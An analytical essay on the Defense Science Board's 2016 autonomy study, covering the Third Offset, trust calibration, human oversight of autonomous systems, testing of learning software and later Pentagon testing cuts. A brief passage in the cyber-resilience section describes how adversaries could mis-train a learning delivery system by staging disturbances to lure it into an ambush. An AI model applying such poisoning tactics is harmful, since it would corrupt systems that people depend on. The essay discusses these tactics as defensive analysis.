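# The Defense Science Board's 2016 Summer Study on Autonomy and the Third Offset

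## Where the study came from and what it meant by autonomy

The *Summer Study on Autonomy* is a 2016 report on how the US military should use machines and software that make decisions within limits set by people. The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee of outside experts that advises the Secretary of Defense, wrote it at the request of the Pentagon's acquisition chief. The board concluded that the Department of Defense had to adopt autonomy faster because it had military value and adversaries would use it too. It treated trust as the issue that wider use depended on, and closed with 26 recommendations.

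The board is a Federal Advisory Committee, a body through which the US government gets advice from outsiders. It advises the Defense Department but does not set policy, and the report opens with a notice that its opinions do not necessarily represent the department's official position. When the board writes that an under secretary "should require" something, the under secretary is free to ignore it. Binding policy on autonomy in weapons already existed in Directive 3000.09, which the board described but could not change.

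### The Third Offset

The study dates from the same years as a larger Pentagon effort called the Third Offset. An offset strategy aims to deter a powerful rival without matching it tank for tank and ship for ship. The United States instead tries to cancel the rival's advantage with technology and new ways of organising and fighting around it. The first offset, in the 1950s, relied on battlefield nuclear weapons to counter the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces in Europe. The second began in the 1970s, after the Soviets had caught up in strategic nuclear arms, and relied on precision-guided conventional weapons. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the third in November 2014, and Deputy Secretary Robert Work became its best-known advocate.

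Work argued for the strategy on the grounds that American superiority was eroding. Cronk (2015), in *Work Calls for Third Offset Strategy to Bolster Future of Warfighting*, reported that he presented it in London that September as a way to strengthen a weakened conventional deterrent. In December he spoke at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. At least two large states, Work (2015) said in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work at the CNAS Inaugural National Security Forum*, were spending heavily to reach rough parity with the United States in guided weapons, while fourteen years of war in the Middle East had slowed the American response. US forces might have to fight their way into a distant region against missiles as accurate as their own, under constant cyber and electronic attack.

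He put autonomy at the centre of the answer partly because of speed. In the transcript of the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum* (2015), a public conversation held on 7 November, Work lists cyber attacks, electronic warfare and missiles coming in at Mach 6 as attacks that leave people almost no time to think. He wanted machines that learn to deal with them. Elsewhere he wanted machines to help people decide better, because he thought an algorithm built on old data would struggle against an enemy who keeps changing strategy. His evidence was a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three personal computers beat grandmasters and supercomputers. This is fairly weak evidence about war, where an enemy can jam the link between a person and the computer.

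Robert Work divided the programme into five building blocks: learning machines; human-machine collaboration, in which the machine helps a person decide; assisted human operations, such as wearable electronics for soldiers; combat teams of crewed and uncrewed systems; and autonomous weapons. He expected rivals to copy all of it and claimed only a temporary advantage. In the December speech he added that businesses were adopting the technology anyway, and that China and Russia were already preparing to use it.

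### How the board did its work

Frank Kendall, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, commissioned the study in November 2014, the month of Hagel's announcement. The group heard briefings from February to July 2015. Work and Kendall spoke to it in March. Other briefers included the Pentagon's director of operational testing, several managers from DARPA (the Pentagon's advanced research agency), and people from IBM, Rolls-Royce and Israel Aerospace Industries.

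Information gathering ended in August 2015, but the co-chairs did not sign the report until 9 June 2016, and it came out that August. Most of the evidence was therefore about a year old at publication, though a few figures date from early 2016. The delay matters in a field moving this quickly. For example, the report does not mention that Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

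The co-chairs were Ruth David, a private consultant, and Paul Nielsen, a retired Air Force major general at the Software Engineering Institute. They led a group of 57 members. Amazon, Google, IBM, Boeing, Lockheed, Los Alamos, Draper and MIT Lincoln Laboratory each had at least one person in the group, and the Applied Physics Laboratory had six. The group also included people from several universities and a number of retired generals and admirals. Its members knew how to build autonomous systems and how the Pentagon buys them. Many also worked for organisations that stood to gain if the Pentagon bought more, which is a reason to look hard at the evidence behind the call for speed.

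The report's chapters never use the phrase "Third Offset." They discuss sustaining military advantage and preparing for a "near-peer" opponent, which is much the same concern. The study's timing, its list of briefers and, most directly, Work's use of its findings connect it to the strategy.

Work cited the study's findings at least twice before the public could read them. At the November forum, according to the Department of Defense transcript, he credited an internal long-range research plan and the board's summer study with pointing the Pentagon towards human-machine teaming. He told the audience that every member of the study had said "we can't prove it, but we believe we are at an inflection point" in artificial intelligence and autonomy. He repeated the point in December, again conceding that there was no scientific proof. The Defense Science Board used similar wording in the published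 study, concluding that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value and calling this "difficult to quantify".

So Work reported the finding accurately, including its caveat, but it is less clear how strongly it supported his strategy. The finding was the shared opinion of a large group of experts, not the result of measurement, and Work had briefed that group himself eight months before he quoted it. He took a judgement about timing from the study, but most of what the board said, including about trust, did not come up in the November conversation.

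### What the 2012 task force had already found

Much of the 2016 study's diagnosis had already appeared in the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). James Shields, who co-chaired the task force behind that report, later sat on the 2016 study. The task force found that the military underused autonomous functions that already worked, including automatic take-off and landing, route planning, and the automatic return to base of aircraft that had lost their radio link. It blamed poor design, weak coordination of research between the services, and the rush to send unmanned systems to Iraq and Afghanistan without enough training or support. Operators also doubted that the systems would behave as intended.

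The task force's most distinctive conclusion was that "levels of autonomy", the numbered scales that many Pentagon-funded studies had used to rank systems from remote control to full independence, were counterproductive. The scales direct attention to the computer rather than to the division of work between the computer and its operator, which is what needs to be designed. They also imply that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission, although an aircraft might fly itself to an area and then need close human direction there. The Defense Science Board proposed replacing the scales with a framework for deciding how to divide mental tasks between people and computers at each level of command and in each phase of the mission.

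The 2016 group kept this outlook and widened the subject. The earlier report is mainly about unmanned vehicles, whereas the later one treats software with no vehicle as equally important. It also puts far more weight on commercial markets, where by 2015 companies were advancing the technology faster than the Pentagon was and selling it to everyone. The 2016 group also added two harder problems. The first was software that keeps learning after delivery, so that the tests it passed no longer cover its behavior. The second was command and control, meaning how commanders direct such systems, which the 2012 task force had called important and unsolved and then set aside. The 2016 group did discuss it, though mostly by listing what commanders would need.

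### The definition

According to the Defense Science Board, autonomy "results from delegation of a decision to an authorized entity", which may then act "within specific boundaries". The report's summary adds that this entity is a software algorithm. By this definition, autonomy begins when a person with authority hands over a particular decision and sets limits on it.

The study also distinguishes autonomous systems from automated ones, which follow prescriptive rules that permit no deviation. An autonomous system must be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action" to achieve its goals, using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation.

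The third part is a disclaimer, in which the board concedes that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense. The members therefore preferred at times to speak of autonomous "capabilities" rather than autonomous systems. They cited an article on the myths of autonomous systems whose lead author, Jeffrey Bradshaw, was a member of the study. Later they made a similar point about war, writing that every act of war has to conform to policy and that in this sense no behaviour is completely autonomous. This counters the idea that an autonomous machine is under nobody's authority. It also fits the 2012 task force's objection to ranking whole systems, because a capability can be autonomous while the vehicle carrying it is mostly under remote control.

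The two main parts of the definition are delegation, which is a relation between a person and a system, and composing and selecting courses of action, which is how the system works internally. A system can have one without the other, but the report gives no term for such a system.

### Autonomy at rest and in motion

The board then sorted autonomous systems into two categories. Autonomy at rest operates in software and includes planning tools and expert advisory systems. Autonomy in motion operates in the physical world and includes robots and self-driving vehicles.

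The study uses Amazon to illustrate both autonomy at rest and autonomy in motion. As an online bookseller, Amazon had no shop assistant who knew a regular customer's tastes, so it built a recommendation engine, a form of autonomy at rest, that worked them out from large amounts of data. When the company moved beyond books, its warehouses became a bottleneck, and in 2012 it bought Kiva Systems, which made mobile warehouse robots, an example of autonomy in motion. The example explains the terms well, but it is much weaker as evidence of what autonomy is worth. It consists largely of a chart of Amazon's revenue over twenty years, and the study acknowledges that autonomy was only one factor in the company's success.

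Three cases show where these distinctions hold and where they slip.

A thermostat that switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21 meets only the first half of the definition. The householder has delegated a decision to it and set the boundaries, but it follows one fixed rule and has no alternatives to choose between. The board's distinction clearly makes it automated rather than autonomous, which seems right. A thermostat that learned when people were at home and chose among heating schedules would start to qualify as autonomous. It would then count as "autonomy in motion" even though it stays fixed to a wall, because the board uses "in motion" to mean having a physical presence.

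An air-defence system is harder to classify. Many such systems, the Defense Science Board explains, have two modes. In manual mode, the operator works with the system to identify and validate a target and then launches an interceptor. In automatic mode, the system detects and engages targets while the operator watches and can call off an engagement. The report describes the system in this mode as engaging targets "autonomously", but whether it meets the report's own definition depends on the software. If the rule is to fire at anything above a certain speed on a certain heading, the system is automated in the same way as the thermostat. If it weighs several incoming missiles against a limited stock of interceptors and works out which to engage first, it is selecting among courses of action and is arguably autonomous. An observer could not tell the two apart from outside, and in both cases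 people have handed over a great deal to the system. The distinction between automated and autonomous is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a system is, since a fixed rule connected to a missile launcher can kill the wrong people without any autonomy in the board's sense.

The third case is a planning tool that directs aircraft, such as the one the report describes. Drawing up the master plan for a day's air attacks took 12 hours and, in a large operation, as many as 40 or 50 people. The board wanted software that could help produce a new plan within an hour. Such a tool constantly composes and compares courses of action, so it meets the second half of the definition more clearly than the air-defence system does. But if a commander still approves the plan, it is not obvious which decision has been delegated to the software. The best answer is probably the choice of which options the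 commander sees, a real decision that is easy to overlook.

The same tool is also hard to place in the other distinction, between autonomy at rest and autonomy in motion. It is software, so it counts as autonomy at rest, but it produces plans for aircraft to bomb targets. That category makes sense when a person reads and approves each plan. If the tool were connected directly to unmanned aircraft, however, the at-rest software would control a system in motion. The two terms work better as names for parts of a system than for whole systems.

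The at-rest category is still useful, because a discussion confined to robots would count remotely operated machines as autonomous and leave out software that has no body. By the Defense Science Board's figures, the Pentagon had more than 11,000 unmanned aircraft, about 40 percent of its fleet, but people remotely operated the vast majority of its unmanned systems. The software left out would include programs that search captured phones and laptops to map a terrorist network, block attacks on military computer networks, forecast unrest or decide where to send spare parts. A 2017 Navy study also used the terms "at rest" and "in motion".

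Software of this kind can shape the use of force long before anyone fires, by determining what a commander knows and which choices look available. Work's best example of human-machine collaboration, the F-35, uses such software. He valued the piloted fighter as a flying computer that gathers data from its sensors, analyses it and shows the result inside the pilot's helmet.

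## Trust and trustworthiness

The Defense Science Board distinguished trustworthiness, which is how competent, reliable and sound a system is for its mission, from trust, which is a judgement people make about the system and can get wrong. Operators may rely on a poor system because its displays look convincing, or refuse to use a good one because an earlier version failed.

The board wanted engineers to establish a system's trustworthiness at design time and operators to be able to check it again during use, because trustworthiness varies with the circumstances. A warehouse robot works on a floor that its owner has mapped and kept clear, but a military system often has to operate in unprepared places against an enemy trying to make it fail. Tests before delivery cannot cover all of those conditions. People therefore need to be able to tell, in the middle of a mission, whether the system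 is still inside its envelope of competence, the range of conditions in which they can rely on it, and to act if it is not.

The goal is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the system's trustworthiness. The board warned that both over-trust and under-trust lead people to misuse a system, and it did not rank one error above the other. A commander who trusts a system too much sends it where it will fail, while one who trusts it too little leaves a working function switched off, as the 2012 task force had found, or sends soldiers to do a dangerous job that a machine could have done. Calibration is a sensible design goal because simply trying to raise trust would produce more over-trust. It is less helpful for a particular decision because the two errors can have very different consequences. Too little trust in a planning tool may waste an afternoon, while too much trust in an air-defence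 system can get a friendly aircraft shot down.

### Six barriers

The study lists six characteristics that can undermine trust even in a carefully built system. To illustrate them, this section uses an invented program that plans deliveries to remote bases and sends driverless trucks to make them.

Machines sense and reason differently from people. The trucks may use radar and laser sensors where a driver would use their eyes, and a neural network may reach a decision in a way no driver would. A supervisor therefore cannot predict the program's mistakes by imagining what would confuse a person.

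Machines often have poor awareness of themselves and their surroundings. It is much harder for a system to detect that its design assumptions no longer hold than to measure a low battery. For example, an enemy might broadcast false satellite signals, and a truck might calculate its position from them. Once a system detects such a problem, it also has to adapt.

The third barrier is a group of four missing qualities:

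- Observability means that human and machine teammates can see the system's current state and other relevant information.
- Predictability means that they get enough advance signs to anticipate what it will do next.
- Directability means that they can correct or stop it in time.
- Auditability means that it keeps a permanent, understandable record of the reasoning behind its decisions.

A system can have some of these without the others. A truck that appears on a live map is observable, but it is barely directable if a stop command takes a minute to reach it. Auditability is probably the hardest of the four to achieve. Engineers can easily log a neural network's inputs and outputs, but these logs are not a comprehensible record of its reasoning, and the board did not explain how to get one.

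The fourth barrier to trust is that the operator and the system may not be working toward the same goal. The board cites airliner accidents in the 1990s in which the crew tried to stay on the approach path while the flight computer carried out a go-around, the manoeuvre for abandoning a landing. Better training helps, but the board thought future systems might also need some representation of the operator's goals.

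Bad interfaces make all of this worse, since pointing and clicking is slow when a situation is changing quickly.

Some systems keep learning after they are tested, so their test results become a less reliable guide to how they will behave. The board suggested giving human teammates a training history for such a system, much as people use a soldier's rank and service record to judge what to expect from a new colleague. A training history is less dependable than a service record, though, because one bad update can make software incompetent overnight, which rarely happens to a soldier with ten good years behind them.

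### In the loop and on the loop

A system with a human in the loop needs a person's approval before it takes an action, while a system with a human on the loop acts under the supervision of a person who can intervene. The study compares the two in a diagram with three kinds of action, which the driverless truck can illustrate.

Suppose the truck is carrying water to a base and comes to a closed bridge. It could take another paved road, which is within both its design and its orders. It could drive through a shallow river, which is outside its designed constraints because its engineers never meant it to enter water. It could also deliver the water to a nearer base whose pump has failed. The truck is able to drive there, but the delivery is outside its operational context because nobody ordered it.

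In the diagram, a supervisor in the loop confirms the detour but refuses the river crossing and the change of destination. A supervisor on the loop lets the truck take the detour without asking, and may also let it cross the river or change destination to take advantage of an opportunity. On-the-loop oversight therefore allows the system a wider range of actions.

The comparison is not quite fair. A supervisor in the loop could also approve the river crossing, so the extra freedom comes from the supervisor's authority. The diagram also groups together two very different permissions. Changing the destination means using knowledge of the mission, which people are often good at, while approving the river crossing means overruling the engineers without any test results.

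Supervision also depends on a person being able to take over. The board said that people's failure to do so had been a major problem throughout the history of automation. Someone busy with another task cannot suddenly diagnose a complicated fault, and nobody can intervene at all if an autonomous truck loses its radio link. The board's proposals included systems that explain their actions and monitor their own condition, but much of the time safety has to depend on how engineers build and test the system.

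### Building for change and attack

The first five recommendations deal with that work. In Recommendation 1, the board asked the Pentagon's acquisition chief to require modular design, in which engineers can replace one part of the software with little effect on the rest. Core functions would change slowly and outer ones quickly. Deciding on the modules early would also allow the division of work between people and machines to change. In the delivery program, engineers could improve the route planner without changing the brakes or retesting the whole system.

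This works well when the connections between modules are simple, but machine learning makes them more complex. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI and autonomous systems, warns that AI models commonly depend strongly on the systems around them and on operating conditions, in ways that are hard to anticipate. For example, a new camera module might produce better images that the old obstacle detector misreads.

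Recommendation 1 also calls for red teams at every stage. These are independent groups that attack their own side's systems as an enemy would. Early on, they can attack a concept in simulation, while it is still easy to change. Later, they can attack the finished system and its human operators together.

Recommendation 2 concerns cyber resilience. The board was less worried about attacks on confidentiality, which steal secrets, than about attacks on availability, which stop a system working, and attacks on integrity, which corrupt what it does. Safety features can also be a weakness. For example, an enemy who can trigger a truck's return-to-base mode can stop a delivery.

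The board also warned that adversaries could "mis-train" a learning system by presenting misleading circumstances. In the delivery example, they could stage small, harmless disturbances along the safest road until the program learned to avoid it, then wait in ambush beside the alternative. They would not have to break into any computer. The board recommended self-monitoring, redundancy, comparison with a baseline, and an alert to the operator when something looks wrong. Comparing the program's choices with those of an earlier, frozen copy could reveal the mis-training, but it would also flag changes that came from useful learning.

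### Testing software that learns

The board called the Pentagon's existing testing methods inadequate for software that learns and adapts. A conventional test compares a result with a known correct answer, but learning software may have no single correct answer, and its behaviour changes with experience. The Pentagon also separated developmental testing, which helps builders find faults, from operational testing, which establishes whether troops can use the system in realistic conditions. The board thought this separation conflicted with the commercial practice of releasing software in small increments and testing each one.

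In Recommendation 3, the board asked the two testing offices to develop new methods and proposed starting with logistics. Testers can measure whether an order arrived, and expert logisticians can quickly judge whether a plan is good. Developers would first deliver a program that fills orders from available stock. Once users had tried it, developers could add a function that anticipates needs, for example by sending supplies ahead of bad weather. Each release would go through a simulation that includes human mistakes, and developers would return to the previous version if users found the new behaviour unacceptable.

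Logistics is a good choice for learning how to run such a process. Good results there are weaker evidence that the process will work elsewhere, because the board chose logistics for its clear measures of success, whereas commanders may disagree for years about whether a battle plan was good.

Recommendation 4 extends testing across the system's whole life, including hostile conditions such as cyber attack and jamming. Recommendation 5 calls for modelling and simulation throughout. A simulator runs thousands of cases, and testers then run live trials at the extremes of the system's range to check whether the real machine behaves as it did in simulation. Israel Aerospace Industries had used the Gazebo simulator in this way to measure behaviour statistically. Simulation can also help during use, as on the Navy's Aegis combat system, where a second processor lets operators see the effect of a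 new function before it is added to the system in control.

Testing in simulation depends on an accurate simulator. The board found that some Pentagon programmes built models to compare early designs but failed to update them as the design changed, so even thousands of successful runs would mostly show that the old design worked.

### What a clean test record is worth

An illustrative calculation, not taken from the study, shows why updates are such a problem. Suppose the trucks complete n deliveries without a failure, and the deliveries are independent and representative of real use. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5 percent, or about 3/n. So 3,000 deliveries without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. At 100 deliveries a day, that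 could still mean a failure every ten days.

Suppose that a software update changes the trucks' behaviour in a tenth of situations. About 2,700 of the old trials still apply to the other nine-tenths. There is no evidence about the changed tenth, where the new version could in principle fail every time, so the upper bound on the overall failure rate rises to about 10 percent.

Another 300 deliveries without a failure in the changed situations would bring the bound back to 0.1 percent, but only if the engineers know which situations those are. If they can't tell where the behaviour changed, they have to repeat all 3,000 trials, which is the best argument for modular design. If the program learns from every delivery, even the original 3,000 trials did not test one fixed program.

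An enemy weakens the evidence further by looking for conditions that the trials did not cover, which will then occur far more often in war than they did in testing.

### Catastrophic failure and missing methods

Soon after publication, the Federation of American Scientists wrote in *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"* that the board had not considered catastrophic failure modes "in any depth". This criticism seems largely fair for the chapter on trust. The board repeatedly mentioned "high-regret" outcomes and gave them as a reason for red teams, but the chapter does not trace a military example from a first fault to a disaster or discuss how a small error might spread through many systems at once.

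The omission matters because ordinary testing is poor at finding such failures. An average failure rate counts a lost pallet and a destroyed convoy as one failure each. Copies of the same program also share the same flaws, so a hundred trucks may all fail on the same morning, and tests of them can't be treated as independent trials. Red teams can search for cases like these, but finding none does not show how probable they are.

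The remedies also depend on testing methods that the board said did not yet exist. It called for research on how to judge whether a learning system is ready for use, and on how to test for emergent behaviour, which arises when many devices interact. The 2012 task force had already recommended testing of autonomous systems as a research priority, among others, according to slides from a conference of NDIA, a defence-industry association. The 2016 group still wanted the Pentagon to adopt autonomy faster in the meantime.

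One reply is that people develop test methods by using them, which is why the board wanted to begin with logistics. That is reasonable where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. For other systems, the board said a decision to deploy must rest on trust that there will be no high-regret consequences. But Recommendations 1 to 5 set no standard of evidence for that trust and do not require officials to wait until the test methods exist.

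### Pentagon testing in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon now has much of the written guidance that the board wanted. Under the December 2024 manual, testers keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. Program managers must define what will trigger new tests after a system enters service. Testers must also support ways to return to an earlier version, watch for data drift (a change in the inputs a system receives) and include attempts to poison the system's data in their tests. The hidden data addresses a tension in the board's advice, since testers who work closely with developers can lose their independence.

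The Department of Defense published two further guides in 2025. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* lists calibrated trust and emergent behaviour as areas to test, and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* covers machines that work with few or no human operators.

Testing methods are less advanced than the written guidance. On its page about AI testing, the Pentagon's developmental test office describes the tools as "still emerging". The main operational testing manual came out in 2024, eight years after the board asked for a new approach to software that learns. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. As issued, it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, until test procedures for these important kinds of AI mature.

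General testing policy also lagged. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles and using digital twins, detailed virtual copies of a system. These recommendations are similar to the study's Recommendations 4 and 5. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's thirteen recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. In an August 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), lawmakers wrote that the Pentagon had not yet carried out any of them.

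Meanwhile, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the operational test office, DOT&E, from 126 authorised civilian positions, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (Breaking Defense, 2026). The services' own agencies conduct operational tests, while DOT&E oversees them and reports to Congress. In *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memo of 27 May, Hegseth wrote that the office had redundant functions that hindered rapid deployment. He expected to save $300 million a year.

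The starting figure is uncertain because the unit-by-unit numbers in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to only 89 positions before the cut. They also show a partial recovery to 45 positions by January 2026, with the cyber assessment programme back to nine of its original ten. The number of weapon programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, though some left the list because the Pentagon cancelled or merged them.

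GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar areas, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. The end of a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes, as Military Times reported in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). These findings cover weapons in general, but AI adds to the work because someone has to build the hidden test data and retest after updates.

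DOT&E remains legally independent, and its leadership described its evaluations as rigorous and independent in the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). But by the end of July 2026 the Pentagon had removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, citing operational security. The reports were one of the few sources of evidence for judging that claim available to the lawmakers and members of the public whose trust the board had wanted to earn. The Project On Government Oversight, a campaign group, found that the files were still reachable in mid-August although the links had gone, and posted its own links to them.

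The Pentagon office that oversees responsible AI was also understaffed, with three of its ten positions filled by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

Pressure for speed has also grown. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, describe a January 2026 strategy that requires the Pentagon to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release and lets a new board waive testing rules not set by law. They also report that US Central Command used Claude, a generative model of the kind the 2024 testing manual had set aside, to help produce and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first day of its campaign against Iran. They worry about both errors the Defense Science Board described. Fluent recommendations with precise coordinates can lead operators to defer too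 readily, and if nobody has mapped a model's failures, operators who run into them will learn to work around the model.

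## Faster adoption: what the study recommended and what followed

The board argued for fielding more autonomous systems sooner because autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value. It said that commercial markets were driving the technology, so adversaries could buy it, and that the Pentagon's own processes were too slow to stay ahead. Frank Kendall, who had commissioned the study, agreed, writing in a cover memo quoted by Inside Defense that adversaries were "developing autonomous systems at a rapid rate".

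### Testing the premises

The tipping point is the hardest premise to check, since the board called it difficult to quantify. The board's evidence was mostly a list of commercial successes. Card companies screened more than 1,200 transactions a second and flagged fraud within 10 milliseconds. Google's password classifiers cut the number of accounts that spammers took over by 99.5 percent. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments within 30 seconds, drawing on 12 million pages of medical text. Unlike the Google figure, which measures a result, the Watson figures cover only speed and the amount of text, not whether patients did better. IBM later dropped the product.

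The Defense Science Board's forecast of when different abilities would arrive is a better test. It expected scene understanding and general-purpose reasoning only in the long term, and AI models now do both. It expected "provably correct emergent behavior" in the near term, but engineers still cannot guarantee what complex groups of machines will do together. The board was right that the technology was about to advance rapidly, and if anything it was too cautious. But it was too optimistic about how soon engineers could show that the technology was trustworthy, which weakens the case for adopting it quickly.

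The commercial premise has held up well, but the board listed three ways in which military conditions are harder. Military systems face unprepared surroundings and hostile opponents, which already make trust difficult, and their users may have no people to fall back on. Companies can automate the easy parts of a job and leave the rest to people, but the military may be unable to do this where the enemy is jamming communications.

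These differences also limit what adversaries can buy. The board's example was a $400 quadcopter sold on Alibaba, with autonomous flight control and a thermal sensor, which could carry one kilogram for 18 minutes. Such a drone could find a patrol or drop a grenade on it, but it falls far short of a system that keeps working under jamming and deception, which consumer companies have little reason to build. China would therefore have to develop the difficult military parts itself, as the Pentagon would.

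The claim that the Pentagon is slow has the best support. Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary of defense from 2021 to 2025, had her staff map the department's system for developing technology. Hicks and Sherman (2026) report in *Move Fast and Scale* that the team found more than 40 barriers and several "valleys of death", the gaps between stages where promising projects run out of money or sponsors. Hicks had her own reforms to defend, but the complaint is much older than her tenure. In 2019 one expert panel made 93 recommendations for fixing defence procurement.

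The study's main example of rapid fielding is the MRAP, an armoured vehicle that Defense Secretary Robert Gates rushed to Iraq and Afghanistan. Troops in MRAPs suffered about 75 percent fewer casualties than troops in Humvees. But the programme used only proven technology and had an almost unlimited budget, so it offers little evidence of how fast the Pentagon could safely field software that learns.

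### The arms-race objection

Chinese planners could make nearly the same argument as the board, with the United States as the adversary. Each country would then hurry because the other was hurrying, and both might end up with poorly tested weapons and no lasting lead. AI researchers warned of this danger in an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published on 28 July 2015, writing that if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons, "a global arms race is virtually inevitable". The board cited the letter, but mainly as a sign that public opposition to lethal systems might spread to harmless ones.

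One could reply from the board's premises that companies will keep improving the technology for their own customers, that armies will adapt it, and that inspectors cannot verify limits on software by counting, as they can with missiles. A country that holds back alone would then face autonomous weapons without having any, and perhaps without knowing how to stop them.

Whether this reply works depends on how rivals would respond to restraint. Suppose two countries each choose between rushing a system into service and testing it for two more years, and each would rather they both test than both rush. If each gains by rushing whatever the other does, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and both will rush. But if each prefers to test as long as the other does, restraint can last, provided each can see that the other is testing. The board in effect assumed a prisoner's dilemma without arguing that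 rivals were in one.

The reply is most convincing for logistics and for defences against autonomous weapons, which would be worth having even if no rival sped up. It is weaker for purpose-built weapons, because governments set the pace there and the board itself says commercial technology is not enough.

Another worry is that leaders will be more willing to start wars in which fewer of their own soldiers die. The board's list of difficult questions includes whether autonomy might leave the United States "less deterred" from pursuing its foreign policy objectives. The board did not answer the question, and the wording does not make clear whether its members saw this as a danger or an advantage. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary on the study accepted that machines can make war easier and safer for American troops, and added that elected leaders still decide whether to fight. That is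 true, but it does not address the worry that they would decide differently.

### Why reform came first

The 26 recommendations fall into three groups. Recommendations 1 to 11 would change how the whole department works. Recommendations 12 to 21 are demonstration projects meant to strengthen operational pull, the demand for a technology from the forces that would use it. Recommendations 22 to 26 are stretch problems, which are competitions to develop technology that is not yet ready.

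The board considered the department-wide reforms more important and more urgent than any single programme. A good prototype fails if the services have nobody trained to operate it, no budget to buy it and no accepted way to test it, and the next prototype will fail for the same reasons. The demonstrations were therefore trials of the reforms as well as the machines. Partly because budgets were tight, the board decided against recommending major new programmes.

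Recommendations 1 to 5 cover engineering and testing, Recommendation 10 covers public engagement, and the other reforms deal with people and organisation. In Recommendation 6, the board asked the service chiefs to experiment early, using commercial equipment where they could, and to let operators draft tactics while engineers were still building. It took the idea from wartime programmes that bought a little equipment, tried it and then bought more. It also wanted the primary measure of performance to be the time from concept to first fielding. This fits badly with the chapter on trust, because under that measure every week of testing counts against a programme and finding a fault earns it no credit.

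Recommendation 7 is about the workforce. The board wanted exchanges with companies that lasted months rather than days, reservists who trained inside technology firms, and a career code so the services could track their few specialists. It also recommended bonuses to retain these specialists, since companies could pay them more.

Recommendation 8 concerns technology discovery. The Pentagon already had offices that watched foreign and commercial research, but the board thought reading about a technology was too slow a way to understand it. It wanted government and non-profit laboratories to buy products on the market, build prototypes and find out how each side might use or defeat the technology.

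For Recommendation 9, the board compared two ways of managing autonomy from the top. The first was a central office with its own staff and money, like the organisation that fought roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. Such offices move quickly, but the services had often struggled to take over their products. The board preferred the second option, an executive committee of senior officials from the services and defence agencies. The committee could settle disputes over money and policy while the services kept ownership of the systems. The Pentagon had managed stealth technology this way and was doing the same with electronic warfare.

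Recommendation 11, on countering adversary autonomy, was meant to avoid repeating a mistake the board saw in cyberspace, where the United States had concentrated on attack, neglected its own defences, and was now paying heavily to patch them. The deputy secretary would set up a group to build copies of enemy autonomous systems as test targets and find ways to deceive or overload them. A standing red team would play the adversary, intelligence agencies would give foreign systems higher priority, and the opposing side in training exercises would get autonomous equipment. This is probably the easiest of the reforms to defend, because it is useful whether or not the United States fields much autonomy of its own.

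### The demonstration projects

The board said that work on all ten projects could start immediately.

| Project | Purpose | Lead body | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attack warning | Combine secret and public data to spot attacks | National Security Agency | $50m over 3 years |
| Onboard sensing | Process surveillance data on the aircraft | DARPA | $80m over 3 years |
| Seized media | Extract intelligence from captured devices within hours or days | Defense Intelligence Agency, Special Operations Command | $20–30m over 2–3 years |
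| Radio spectrum | Share and contest frequencies in near real time | Army, Air Force and Navy laboratories and centres; DARPA | $400m over 5 years, plus $180m over 3 years |
| Mine clearance | Find and destroy sea mines without sending people into the minefield | Navy littoral combat ship office | $60m a year for 3 years |
| Cyber response | Block attacks faster than people can | Cyber Command | $50m a year for 2–3 years |
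| Offensive mining | Deliver mobile mines by large UUV (unmanned undersea vehicle) | Navy, DARPA | $60m over 3 years |
| Aircraft for ground troops | Give small units a shared team of ten or more drones | Marine Corps, DARPA, Office of Naval Research | $40m over 3 years |
| Predictive logistics | Plan supplies from records of past missions | Naval Supply Systems Command | $10m over 2 years |
| Rapid deployment | Build a robotic warehouse that can move | Army Combined Arms Support Command | $30m over 3 years |

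The eight projects outside logistics total between $1.11 billion and $1.17 billion, of which radio spectrum accounts for $580 million. At the time, military planners assigned frequencies largely by hand and in advance. The board wanted radios, sensors and jammers to coordinate frequencies among themselves as conditions changed, first between a few systems and eventually among thousands across a theatre of war.

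The case for onboard sensing was that cameras were improving faster than the radio links that carry their images, and even than computer processors. Aircraft could film a whole city in high resolution but could not send all the footage to the ground, and analysts still searched the mostly irrelevant video by hand. DARPA would adapt software that already combined data from several sensors on the ground and install it on an unmanned aircraft the size of a business jet. The software would pick out objects such as vehicles, work out how they related to one another, and estimate the threat they posed. It would then send only what mattered, using no more bandwidth than an enemy's jamming was likely to leave. In the final test, during a Red Flag air combat exercise, it would look for surface-to-air missiles.

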